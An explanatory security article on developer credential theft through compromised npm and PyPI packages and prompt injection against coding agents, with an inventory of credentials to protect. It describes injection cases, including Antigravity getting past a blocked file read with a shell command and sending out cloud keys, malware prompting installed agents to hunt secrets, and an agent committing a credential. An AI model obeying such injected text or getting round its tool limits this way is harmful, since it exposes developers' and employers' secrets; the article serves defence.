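# How compromised packages and prompt injection lead to stolen developer credentials, and how to prevent it

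## Developer credentials and how packages and AI agents can reach them

Software developers use credentials such as passwords, access tokens, API keys and SSH keys to prove who they are to other systems. Most credentials in daily use are tokens, strings of characters that a program presents to gain access, and a token usually works for anyone who has a copy. Attackers steal credentials in two main ways. One is supply-chain compromise, which can start with a software package, a bundle of reusable code that developers download from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). An attacker adds malicious code to the package, and the code reaches the machines of the people who install it. A newer method, prompt injection, targets the coding agents that many developers now work with. These agents are AI models with tools for reading files, running commands and using the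 network, and an attacker can write text that they will treat as an instruction.

### What a stolen credential opens

Ines, a hypothetical developer, maintains a small JavaScript library in her spare time and builds a web service at work. Her laptop holds four credentials that matter here.

Ines's GitHub token lets a program download her employer's private code from GitHub, the hosting service, and push changes to it. Her cloud key lets a program start servers and read the databases on them, within whatever limits her employer set, and a thief can use it to run machines at the employer's expense. Her AI provider key allows calls to a language model that are billed to the account, so a thief would mostly use it to run up charges, but could also take any files the account keeps with the provider. Unlike the other credentials, her npm publishing token endangers strangers, because whoever holds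 it can release a new version of her library, under her name, to every project that depends on it. Package worms spread by doing this with one stolen token after another.

Publishing tokens often have to work when nobody is present to give the second proof of identity that two-factor authentication requires, so npm let maintainers create tokens that skip this step. Until the summer of 2026, anyone holding a leaked token of this kind could, besides publishing packages, take over the account, create further tokens and add a maintainer, according to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). Revoking the original token therefore did not necessarily end the thief's access. GitHub, which owns npm, has since blocked those actions. The tokens can still publish packages directly, but GitHub aims to end that in January 2027. After that, they will only be able to read private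 packages and stage releases, which a maintainer must approve.

Build jobs use a second set of credentials, which are not kept on the laptop. A build job is an automated task, usually run on a rented server, that starts when Ines pushes a change. It tests the code and, for a release, publishes it. The job needs a token to fetch the code, perhaps a cloud key to deploy it, and a way to prove to npm that it may publish. In the attacks GitHub reviewed in 2026, intruders who got code running in a minor build job then looked for a way into the release and publishing jobs, which hold credentials with more access.

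### Why packages and agents run with the developer's permissions

Laptop operating systems mostly grant permissions to user accounts, not individual programs. If a developer can open the file that holds their npm token, so can any program they start, including one they have never heard of.

Installing a package can start such a program. The command that installs Ines's dependencies also fetches their own dependencies, often hundreds of packages. For most of npm's history, any of these packages could include an install script, which is code that runs automatically during installation. npm's documentation page *scripts* explains that npm passes the script's text to the system shell, the command interpreter that Ines types into. According to *RIP post/preinstall scripts*, by the security company Semgrep, the script runs with full privileges. Very few packages need install scripts, and the essay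 *npms defaults are bad* (2026) attributes the legitimate cases mostly to packages that compile C or C++ code on the user's machine. It also points out that two rival package managers, pnpm and Bun, already blocked install scripts by default.

npm followed in July 2026. Version 12 runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has approved them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) sets out. This is a real improvement, though a narrower one than it may sound. A package exists to be run, and the next time Ines starts her web service or its tests, the package's code executes with the same permissions the install script would have had. GitHub explains the attackers' preference for install scripts by speed: they collect credentials at once, with no wait for somebody to use the package. Blocking the scripts takes that speed away and spares people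 who install a bad release but never run it.

A coding agent gets its access in the same way, because it and every command it runs are programs that Ines started. Makers of agents require approval for some actions, but by default they allow many others without it. Cursor's *Agent Security* states that in the Cursor editor, reading files and searching code need no approval, while sensitive actions do. According to Anthropic, Claude Code in manual mode shows a prompt before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder. However, the University of Vermont's guidance on Claude Code warns that the agent's shell commands can reach the same files as its file tools, secrets included, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other. A sandbox can limit which files, commands and network addresses the agent can reach, but without one the agent can read any file that Ines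 can.

### Why models follow instructions from strangers

This matters mainly because an agent can act on instructions that didn't come from Ines. Its language model receives the vendor's rules, her request, the file it just opened and the web page it just fetched as one stream of text, and predicts what comes next from that stream.

The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, using examples that Riley Goodside had posted the day before. Goodside had asked the model GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence contained an instruction to ignore the directions above and write something silly. GPT-3 followed that instruction, even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a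 web form and the site's code pastes it into a query. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command. Willison hoped for a similar solution in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the model designs of the time.

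In the translation example, the attacker types directly into the program. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) instead put instructions where a model would later fetch them, such as on a web page, and called this indirect prompt injection. In demonstrations against Bing's GPT-4 chat, text invisible to the person viewing a page still steered the model. They argued that when a model can call other programs, having it process a stranger's text comes close to running a stranger's code. This is the form that threatens Ines, because she will never type an attack into her own agent but will often ask it to read text that other people wrote.

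Vendors wrap each stretch of text in markers that label it as the user's words, the model's own reasoning or the output of a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models rely on these markers internally to identify the source of text. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, using identical passages inside different markers so the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. When they then labelled text written in the style of a user as tool output, the classifier gave a 76 to 88% probability across four models that the text came from the user, which showed that style had outweighed the label.

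They also ran 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, using the same command each time but varying the wording around it. The success rate was 2% among attempts where the command registered least as user text and 70% among those where it registered most. Changing the wording may change more than the apparent speaker, so this doesn't quite prove the mechanism. They also probed moderate-sized models, much smaller than the largest commercial ones. Still, this is the most direct evidence so far on why labels fail, and it fits the judgment in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) that delimiters and role labels are good practice but not a hard security boundary.

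It is still disputed whether a hard boundary is possible. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C thinks there is a good chance that it is impossible, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) and has no separate categories for data and instructions. Ye and colleagues treat the issue as an open question of design and training.

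Resistance to prompt injection has improved in the meantime. Willison reported in August 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in a test that Anthropic commissioned. The models were running in Claude Code's auto mode, where software approves or blocks each action in place of the user. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found an attack on the same mode later that month, which he says works 80% of the time. The commissioned test covered 72 scenarios, so it is weaker evidence about how the mode would hold up against an attacker who can keep trying new ones.

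### The three conditions for theft through an agent

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together allow theft when an injection gets through: the agent can reach private data, it reads text that an outsider can write, and it can send data out.

Ines's agent meets all of these conditions on an ordinary day. It can open the files that hold her tokens, and it reads documentation, bug reports and the source code of packages. It also has network access. According to VS Code, outbound access is on by default in the sandbox for GitHub's Copilot agent. Sending data out only takes a request for a web address that contains the stolen string, and loading an image counts as such a request.

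In November 2025, the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated these conditions working together, in a case collected by Willison (2026). A web page disguised as an integration guide contained instructions in type too small to notice. Google's coding agent Antigravity read the page and tried to open a project settings file containing Amazon cloud keys. Its file tools blocked access, so it read the file with a shell command. It then sent the keys out through its browser tool. That tool could only visit approved sites, but one of them records incoming requests for anyone who sets up a page there.

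Willison advises removing one of the conditions outright, and he considers the ability to send data out generally the easiest to give up. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting released in June 2026 that limits outbound requests but does not guarantee that injected text will be kept away from the model. Blocking every way to send data out is harder for coding agents. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that an agent without a terminal can still write a harmful line into the source code, which the developer then runs. The three conditions also cover only theft, and an agent that cannot send data out can still delete a database.

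### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this sort of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns source code into something runnable, had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user didn't have permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so it wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

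Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the system, with no way to specify which one it was using at any moment. He proposed that the user pass the compiler a token for one particular file instead of a file name. The token both identifies the file and authorises writing to it. A user without rights to the billing file would have no token for that file to give the compiler.

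A coding agent is a deputy in the same position. It holds Ines's authority and takes requests from whoever wrote the text it reads. David C argues that engineers could repair the compiler, but that a language model is "inherently confusable" because nothing inside it reliably separates her requests from a stranger's. The defence therefore has to sit outside the model. He cites a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading email from the public would then have only the privileges one would give the public. The same reasoning supports using credential brokers, separate programs that add a credential to an approved request so that the agent never holds it.

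### How the two routes differ and how they meet

Malicious code has to run to do harm, but injected text only has to be read by an AI agent that can take actions. npm's new default is a good defence against install scripts, but it has no effect on text injected into a package's documentation. A scanner that looks for harmful code may also miss this text because it can be ordinary English.

Injected text is less reliable, because the model may ignore it, but the attacker doesn't have to work out beforehand where credentials are stored, as the author of ordinary malware does. Liu and colleagues saw this in controlled tests on 2025 versions of Cursor and GitHub Copilot. When a planted file told an assistant to find cloud credentials, the assistant first searched the entire disk, then narrowed the search to the user's home directory, where such files usually are.

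Attackers can combine prompt injection with conventional malware. Liu and colleagues cite a scan in which the security company Snyk checked 3,984 skills, which are shared instruction files that an agent loads to learn a task. Of the skills that Snyk confirmed as malicious, 91% used both methods.

Text that an agent reads can lead it to run malicious code. Willison imagines a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch model files with a certain command before running the tests. The agent obeys, as it would for any honest project, and the command downloads and runs a second package that steals whatever it can find. The 2026 compromise of the coding agent Cline also began with text and led to a tampered release. Malicious code can just as easily plant text for an agent to read. Suppose Ines runs a bad package once, and it adds a line to the instruction file that her agent loads at the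 start of every session. When she hears about the package, she deletes it and replaces her tokens. But the line is still in the file, so the agent reads it in the next session, when it can reach the new tokens.

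## Listing the credentials to protect, and why AI agents add to them

Replacing every token after installing a bad package, as Ines did, works only if she knows which tokens she has. From memory, she would name four credentials: the GitHub token, the cloud key, the AI provider key and the npm token. A thorough search of her laptop and accounts turns up about three times as many, and several exist only because she uses a coding agent.

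### Making the inventory

Ines can start with her accounts. GitHub, npm and most cloud and AI providers have a settings page listing the account's active tokens and keys. The list includes tokens she created years ago and forgot, and if she can't say what a token is for, she can probably revoke it. These pages don't show where copies are stored, so she also has to search her laptop.

There she would look first at files: the package manager's settings, the folder of SSH keys, and the `.env` files in her projects, which are plain-text lists of settings that a program loads when it starts. She would then check environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. Her browser profile holds saved passwords and the cookies that keep her signed in to websites. She would also check her shell history, which records the commands she has typed and sometimes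 includes passwords, and then her editor's and agent's folders. Her repositories' build settings are on GitHub's servers, but they belong on the list because a thief with her GitHub token may be able to alter a job that receives the credentials stored in those settings.

For each credential, she writes down where it is stored, which programs can read it, what it gives access to, how long it will work and who can revoke it. She leaves out the value because anyone who stole a file containing every value would have all her credentials.

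Any program Ines starts can read a key stored in an ordinary file. Developers often move keys into environment variables, which keeps them out of the project folder, but every program that inherits the variable can still read it. An agent may be able to read it in several ways. Microsoft (2026) examined the GitHub Action that runs Claude Code inside build jobs. The action could strip credentials from the environment of shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool could still open a system file that lists the environment variables, including the AI provider key. Researchers found this flaw, and no theft was reported.

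Code editors can expose credentials too. In *CursorJacking*, Roy Paz describes how researchers at the security company LayerX built an extension for the Cursor editor that read the API keys and session tokens in Cursor's local database. The extension needed no special permissions, so a colour theme could do the same. Applications usually keep such credentials in the operating system's keychain, a protected store for passwords. Cursor answered that users are responsible for defining their own trust boundary, and the flaw was still unfixed on April 28, 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

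How long a credential works is easy to neglect, because nothing goes wrong while an old key sits unused. The security company GitGuardian searches public code for leaked credentials, and its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that 64% of the secrets leaked in 2022 still work years later.

Ines's finished inventory might look like this. The details are invented, but the kinds of entry are ordinary.

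| Credential and place | What can read it | What it opens | How long it works | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| npm token, in npm's settings file | Any program Ines starts | Publishing her library | 60 more days | Ines |
| GitHub token, in the keychain | GitHub's command-line tool and any program that runs it | Her employer's private code | No end date | Ines or her employer |
| Cloud key, in a project's `.env` file | Any program Ines starts | Test servers and their database | No end date | The employer's cloud administrator |
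| AI provider key, in an environment variable set by the shell's startup file | Programs that inherit the variable or open the startup file | Model calls billed to her employer | No end date | The manager of the AI account |
| SSH key, in her home folder | Any program Ines starts, though a passphrase protects a copied key | One old server | No end date | The server's administrator |
| Sign-in cookies, in the browser profile | The browser, and malware able to decrypt the profile | Sites where she is signed in, often with no second factor | Days to months | Ines, by ending all sessions |
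| Database password, in shell history | Any program Ines starts | The test database | Until somebody changes it | The database administrator |
| The same password, in a permission her agent saved | Any program Ines starts, and anyone who receives the project folder | The test database | Until somebody changes it | The database administrator |
| Session token, in Cursor's local database | Any program Ines starts, including editor extensions | Her Cursor account | Until she ends the session | Ines |
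| Issue-tracker token, in the agent's tool-server settings | Any program Ines starts | Every ticket she can read or edit | One year | Ines |
| Copies of several of the above, in agent transcripts | Any program Ines starts, and possibly the vendor | Whatever the originals open | As long as the originals | Whoever can revoke the originals |
| Deployment key, in a repository's build settings | Build jobs that receive it | Production servers | No end date | The employer's cloud administrator |

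Filling in the last column before a theft saves time afterward. Ines can revoke her npm token in a minute, but she needs an administrator to revoke the cloud key, and the administrator may be unavailable. The database password is in two rows and probably in the transcripts as well, so if she deletes one copy, the others will still work until the password is changed.

### Checking the list against the malware's

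Shai-Hulud, a family of package worms, searches a fixed list of locations on each machine for credentials. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 GitGuardian found a variant that searches 469 locations, up from 189 in earlier variants. The longer list covers developers' machines, build tools, cloud configuration and the settings of AI tools.

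Ines's table has 12 rows and the worm's list has 469 locations, partly because the list has to cover every victim's software, and no laptop has all of it. It is more useful to compare the kinds of places they cover. The Hacker News mentions caches left by command-line tools, which are missing from Ines's table. Many of these tools save a token after the first sign-in, so she should check each one she has ever signed in to. She should also repeat the comparison over time, because the worm's developers have more than doubled their list.

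Free scanners such as Gitleaks and TruffleHog can do part of the search by looking through files for text that resembles a credential. The Shai-Hulud worm of September 2025 ran TruffleHog on its victims' machines. Running it before an attacker does gives Ines a fair idea of what a thief would collect, although both scanners miss many credentials.

Malware can collect every credential it finds and let its operator work out later what each one opens, but a defender has to choose which to protect first. The Hacker News recommends starting with the credentials used to publish packages, because an attacker can use them to harm strangers. For Ines, that means the npm token, even though a stolen cloud key would do more damage to her employer.

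### Why agents lengthen the list

A coding agent needs a key or session token to reach its model, and another token for each tool server, the program that connects it to a service such as an issue tracker or a database. The unofficial guide *Security checklist* notes that Claude Code keeps its tool-server definitions in a different file from its ordinary settings. Someone who checks only the settings file will miss them.

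Using agents can also create more copies of credentials that developers already have. A developer can let several agents work on one project at once by giving each a worktree, a separate working folder for the same repository. Git leaves `.env` files out of new worktrees because it doesn't track them, and the code often won't run without them. Anthropic documents an option that copies such files, including ones that hold API credentials, into every worktree Claude creates. With three worktrees, Ines would have four copies of her cloud key, including the original.

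The wider the agent's access, the more an attacker gains by taking control of it. Isshiki (一色), who edits the Japanese technology site Deep Insider, describes real attacks, reported by the internet-monitoring company Infrawatch, on coding agents whose control panels were open to the internet. The attacker replaced the language model's address with that of their own server, so what the agent read, wrote and ran passed through that server, and the attacker collected 77 credentials. Infrawatch did not disclose which products were involved or whether anyone used the credentials.

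GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl* report found that leaked credentials for AI-related services in public code on GitHub rose 81% in a year, faster than any other category. Commits (saved sets of changes) made with the help of Cursor, Lovable or Claude Code were rare in late 2024 but numbered in the millions by late 2025. Part of the increase in leaks must come from there being more code, because public commits grew 43% in 2025, according to SecurityBrief US.

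About 3.2% of commits that Claude Code helped to write contained a secret, roughly twice the rate for all public commits. The difference may reflect who uses these tools, since many people who had never programmed now build software with them and might leak credentials at a higher rate with any tool. GitGuardian also says that the human factor remains critical. Measuring how much an agent changes a given developer's risk would require comparing the same developers on similar projects with and without it, which these figures don't do.

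### How a saved permission stores a password

In November 2026 two security companies studied in detail one of these new places where credentials are stored. Claude Code asks for permission before it runs most shell commands. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves a rule in `.claude/settings.local.json` inside the project folder. Some rules cover a pattern, such as any command that starts the tests. Others record one exact command in plain text, including any password in it.

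In *37 Credentials in a JSON File I Thought Was Just Config* (2026), a developer describes finding 37 credentials in a single settings file that synchronised between several machines. They came from commands with a key typed before the program's name. The suggested fix is to set the key as an environment variable beforehand, so that the approved command contains only the program's name. This keeps the key out of the approval rule, but every program that inherits the variable can still read it.

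The application security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for the file between November 1 and 3 and found 104,185 copies. Of these, 1,122 (about 1.1%) contained at least one real credential, and together they held 1,379 distinct credentials. iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets* reports that more than a third of the credentials opened a database directly. There were also 43 SSH logins for public servers, 23 Amazon cloud keys, and 42 tokens for GitHub, GitLab or npm, which a worm could use to spread. Counting older versions of the file, settings that teams share on purpose, and saved agent transcripts, Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 repositories. Apiiro did not test whether they worked, but one organisation that it warned confirmed that its key had been live.

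The file is meant to stay on the developer's machine, so when Claude Code first creates it, it adds the file to a list that git should ignore. That list applies to one user on one computer and isn't copied with the project. According to Apiiro's report, quoted in Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub*, this protection fails if the project is copied to another machine, if the folder becomes a repository later, or if someone has already committed the file.

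Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the forum Hacker News that "historically Claude Code has not done secret scrubbing". He added that many good tools exist for it and that his team was looking into prevention, including basic secret scanning. He argued that the exposed copies must have been created by hand and then checked in, because Claude Code excludes the file when creating it. He recommended auto mode over permission rules. A reader objected that auto mode could expose credentials in the same way, and Cherny answered "Yeah good catch", iTnews reports.

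His explanation doesn't fit the evidence well. Apiiro traced 1,105 repositories with exposed credentials, and in 539 of them Claude was a named co-author of a commit that changed the file, so the agent at least took part in checking those files in. GitGuardian reviewed about 3,000 appearances of credentials in these files and found every one in a rule with exactly the form that the permission prompt writes, according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). This shows that the prompt wrote the rules, but not who created the files. Someone could create a settings file by hand, which skips the automatic exclusion, and then click "don't ask again" for months. So Cherny may be right about some of the files, but they would still contain passwords that Claude Code wrote.

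GitGuardian's count, published on November 9, is much larger than Apiiro's main figure because it covers everything pushed to public GitHub since January 2025, while Apiiro's figure covers what was visible in early November 2026. GitGuardian found 31,088 distinct credentials in 23,276 projects, according to Infobae. Of these, 5,343 (17%) worked when GitGuardian detected them, though some may no longer work. New leaks peaked at 12,535 in April 2026 and fell 92% to 959 in October. GitGuardian doesn't know why they fell and refers the question to Anthropic.

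Credentials also leak outside Git, through published software images and packages. GitGuardian found 613 more credentials in public images on Docker Hub, a service for sharing ready-to-run software, and one Cloudflare token appeared in 559 versions of the same image. The AI security company Lakera had examined npm packages in April. Its *Your AI coding assistant just shipped your API keys* explains that a developer who publishes a project folder as a package can publish the settings file with it. Of roughly 46,500 packages, 428 contained the file, and 33 of those files held live credentials, according to TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026). That is one file in 13, far more than the one in 93 Apiiro found on GitHub, though the sample is small.

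Scanners don't reliably find these credentials. Gitleaks flagged 564 of Apiiro's 1,122 files and TruffleHog flagged 643, while both missed 215. The scanners look for recognisable formats, such as the fixed prefix that some companies put on their keys, so they can miss a database password in the middle of a command, which is often just a word. People can overlook these credentials too. UpGuard, a security company, studied the permissions in 18,470 public settings files of this type and described files in that folder as containing no credentials.

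Claude Code users had reported the problem since August 2025. Until the program strips credentials itself, the reliable fix is for Ines to open the file in each project, replace any credential in it, delete the rule, and add the file to the project's own ignore list, which is shared with the code. Isshiki checked after Apiiro's announcement and found the file in git in three projects, with no credentials in it.

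### Transcripts as a store of credentials

An agent's transcript, or trace, can hold everything the agent read and ran, while a settings file holds only the commands that a developer approved permanently. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains how the theft at the company in October 2026 began with such transcripts.

Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for others, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued it for a storage bucket the two companies shared. An attacker used the key to copy the bucket's contents. These included agent traces, mostly from 2025, from customers whose data Cursor could use for training because they had not turned on Privacy Mode. Cursor says fewer than 0.05% of users had traces exposed, and less than 0.01% of customers had API credentials exposed.

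With credentials from the traces, the attacker got into online services that Cursor used, and from there reached archived source code, customer support data and some credentials that users had sent to the support team. The attacker used another stolen credential to place a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace. It was available for about 11 hours on October 29, and at most 5,000 users received it. The copy opened a backdoor into the developer's machine and sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like credentials, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026). The names gave the attacker a rough list of the credentials on each machine and an idea of which machines to target first.

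Cursor's product systems and app were unaffected. The company replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, limited where some of them can be used, and extended secret scanning to more of its data. In a note on the blog bokonon.ai, Foma (2026) objects that scanning finds a credential only after someone has stored it. An agent that works on real systems has to see credentials, so any record of what it saw will contain them unless the software removes them before writing the record.

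Foma's second example comes from Hermes, another AI agent. Its export function excluded the obvious files, such as `.env` files and session transcripts. But when a request failed, Hermes saved the whole request, including the token, to a file for later diagnosis, and the export function didn't exclude those files. Foma found seven of them on one installation, each with a live token. Hermes now masks the token before writing the file.

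If Ines asks her agent to find all the credentials on her laptop, the agent may print them, and the transcript will then hold the most complete collection of credentials on the machine. She should instead run a scanner herself, outside the agent's session, with the values masked.

At Together AI, which also runs models for other companies, a coding agent itself published the credential that led to a leak. In a notice to customers dated November 21, *Security event* (2026), the company disclosed that some of their prompts from June and July had leaked. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company had collected the prompts for software testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face, a hosting service for AI models and data. The agent committed a credential that opened the private repository while working on one of the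 company's public GitHub projects.

An automated scan caught the mistake and the company reversed the commit, but an outsider had already taken the credential and downloaded the prompts. The outsider then searched the prompts for other people's credentials and tried five of them. Isshiki reports that all five were decoys that a security company had planted. This is good evidence that at least one thief searches stored prompts for keys. Together AI has not published how long the credential was exposed or how many customers were affected. Its remedies include narrower, shorter-lived credentials and a check of every proposed change before merging. It will also store no prompts from new accounts by default.

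The two thefts add copies that Ines can't inspect, because they are on the servers of a vendor or its suppliers. She can turn on a setting such as Privacy Mode for future sessions and ask the vendor to delete what it has already stored, but only replacing the credential protects against a stolen copy.

### Why thieves want AI keys

Anyone can use a stolen AI provider key for computing, whereas a stolen database password is valuable only to someone who wants that database or knows a buyer. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat intelligence group found more buyers and sellers of AI accounts on underground markets in 2026, and that the average advertised price per account more than doubled during the year. Advertised prices don't show what buyers paid, but a rising price alongside a growing number of sellers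 suggests strong demand.

Google also found an exposed server with a system for checking and managing stolen credentials. It held more than 23,800 secrets, including API keys for cloud platforms and AI services. In another case, an attacker used a coding chatbot and a group of AI agents to plan, build and run a harvesting campaign in under six hours, and stole thousands of credentials. The attacker ran the agents from inside a victim's cloud account so that their traffic came from legitimate addresses. Google reports that thieves now also search the configuration files of AI development tools.

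Some buyers want the keys for further attacks. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 underground forums from February to August 2026 and found a seller offering an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer enters the keys, sets a spending limit and supplies a list of targets, and the keys' owners pay for the scans. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. A reseller on the same forums advertised access to the GLM model at about 5 cents per million input tokens, while the official service charges $1.12. Bitsight did not establish that this access was stolen.

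In another theft at Fireworks, intruders took chat transcripts belonging to users of the note-taking service Notion. UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats* reports that the company believes they may have wanted to sell access to language models. Such access can cost the victim a lot. METR, an AI research organisation, put the model use on its stolen key at about $600,000.

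Infrawatch reports that scanners sweeping the internet now look for the credential files of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and several other agents as routinely as they look for website flaws. Ines has reason to rank her AI provider key higher on her list than its access alone would suggest, even though it opens no private code or customer data. The key has no expiry date, every program in her terminal can read it, and a thief can sell it without knowing anything about her employer. She can give it a spending limit and an expiry date the same afternoon, if the provider offers them.

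## Choosing and installing packages

Ines ranked her npm token first because a thief could use it to harm strangers. She faces the same risk from other people's tokens because her projects install code from hundreds of maintainers she has never met. A thief who gets into one of their accounts can publish malware that her next update will install.

### How a compromised package steals credentials

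In July 2018, an attacker broke into the npm account of a maintainer of ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The maintainer had used the same password on several sites and had no two-factor authentication on npm. According to ESLint's *Postmortem for Malicious Packages Published on July 12th, 2018* (2018), the attacker presumably found the password in another site's leaked data, then logged in to npm and created a publishing token.

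At 10:40 UTC on July 12, the attacker used the token to publish a malicious version of eslint-scope, one of the project's packages. Its install script downloaded code that sent the attacker the victim's `.npmrc`, the settings file where npm usually keeps publishing tokens. A user reported the problem at 11:17, and npm removed the release at 12:37. That evening npm revoked every token created before 12:30. The attacker could have stolen tokens from about 4,500 accounts, according to Node Weekly's *A High Level Post Mortem of the eslint-scope Security Incident*, but npm found no sign that the attacker had used any.

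Attackers now have more ways to carry out each step. To get into an account, they may phish the maintainer with a fake website, as they did to an npm maintainer in September 2025 (Krebs on Security, 2025). In 2026 they invited maintainers of Rust packages to video calls about jobs or contracts, then asked them to install a supposedly missing audio codec. Willison notes that this trick led to successful attacks on Rust packages in August. Sometimes they need only a GitHub account. Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the compromise of at least 32 Red Hat packages in June 2026 to one employee's GitHub account.

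The attacker then publishes a release that usually still works normally, so users have no reason to investigate. The added code may run during installation, when a program loads the package, or when the programming language's interpreter starts.

Once running, the malware searches for credentials. The 2018 malware read a single file. Malicious versions of the npm package node-ipc, published in May 2026, looked for 90 categories of credentials, including SSH keys, shell history and AI tool settings, according to The Hacker News' *Stealer Backdoor Found in 3 Node-IPC Versions Targeting Developer Secrets* (2026). Some malware also reads the environment variables of other running programs, so it can find a key that exists only in memory. The malware then sends out what it has collected, often in one ordinary web request.

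### How a stolen token becomes a worm

The eslint-scope attacker collected tokens for other people's packages but apparently never used them. A worm uses stolen tokens automatically. When it finds a working npm token on a maintainer's machine, it looks up which packages the account can publish, adds its own code to them and releases new versions. Anyone who installs one of those versions runs the worm, and if they maintain packages, it spreads to those too.

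The Shai-Hulud worm appeared on npm in September 2025. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) traces it to a single package, @ctrl/tinycolor, and counts over 180 compromised packages by September 23. In May 2026, people claiming links to the group TeamPCP released the worm's source code and invited others to modify it, so new variants may now come from almost anyone.

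On August 26, 2025, a few weeks before Shai-Hulud, attackers began publishing malicious versions of packages belonging to Nx, a platform for managing codebases. According to Arete's *Threat Actors Turn to Supply Chain Attacks to Push Malware*, the malware scanned the disk for credentials and posted what it found. It also checked for command-line AI agents such as Claude Code or Gemini, and prompted any that were installed to look for files likely to hold secrets. This didn't require prompt injection, because the malware was already running with the developer's permissions and could start an agent with any prompt.

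### The attacks of 2026

On May 19, 2026, a variant called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised the @antv charting packages and several others. VPNCentral's *Over 600 npm package versions hit in Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack* lists npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, SSH keys and database connection strings among the attack's targets.

ChainDrop, another variant, began on August 4, and published counts of the packages it compromised differ widely. Muncaster (2026), in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, reports more than 430. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* quotes the security company Aikido, which found 1,381 compromised versions of 868 packages, so the headline's figure is for versions, not packages. The counts of 430 and 868 probably differ because they were made at different times, since the worm was still spreading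 when both articles appeared on August 5. The two billion monthly installs are the packages' normal traffic, and nobody has shown how many people installed a malicious version.

The attacker had taken over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. They added the malware to the project's main branch and immediately made a release, which the project's own build job published. The malicious versions therefore had valid provenance, a signed record of where and how a package was built, but this record couldn't show that the attacker had started the build. Trusted publishing, which lets a build job publish without a stored token, would not have stopped this attack either, because the malware was published by the project's real build job.

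On October 8, attackers published a malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The package had around 12,000 weekly downloads. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that researchers detected the malicious version about 11 minutes later. Tensorlake's isolation didn't protect its customers, because the package's install script ran on their own laptops and build machines. The malware could wipe a victim's home directory after a stolen GitHub token was revoked, so it's safer to remove the malware before revoking the token.

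On November 17, an attacker uploaded a malicious version of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a Python toolkit for building AI agents, to PyPI. PyPI quarantined it after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker, who still had publishing access, uploaded a second malicious version, which stayed available for about eight minutes, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*. TechRadar estimates from the package's usual traffic that people and build systems may have downloaded the two versions about 150 times.

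The malware read `.env` files, credential files for several tools and the environment variables of up to 300 other programs. It also tried to get new tokens from Microsoft's cloud, but nobody has confirmed that it received any, according to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026). The Finnish technology site ETN reports that Microsoft closed the project's source repository as a precaution and could not say at the end of November when it would reopen.

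### Fixed versions

Projects often accept a range of versions for each dependency, so an ordinary install can pick up a release that is five minutes old. ESLint's maintainers responded to the 2018 theft by recommending lockfiles. A lockfile lists the exact version of every package in a project, including the dependencies of dependencies. It usually also includes a hash of each package, which is a fingerprint calculated from the package's contents. The command `npm ci` installs only the listed versions and rejects any package whose hash doesn't match.

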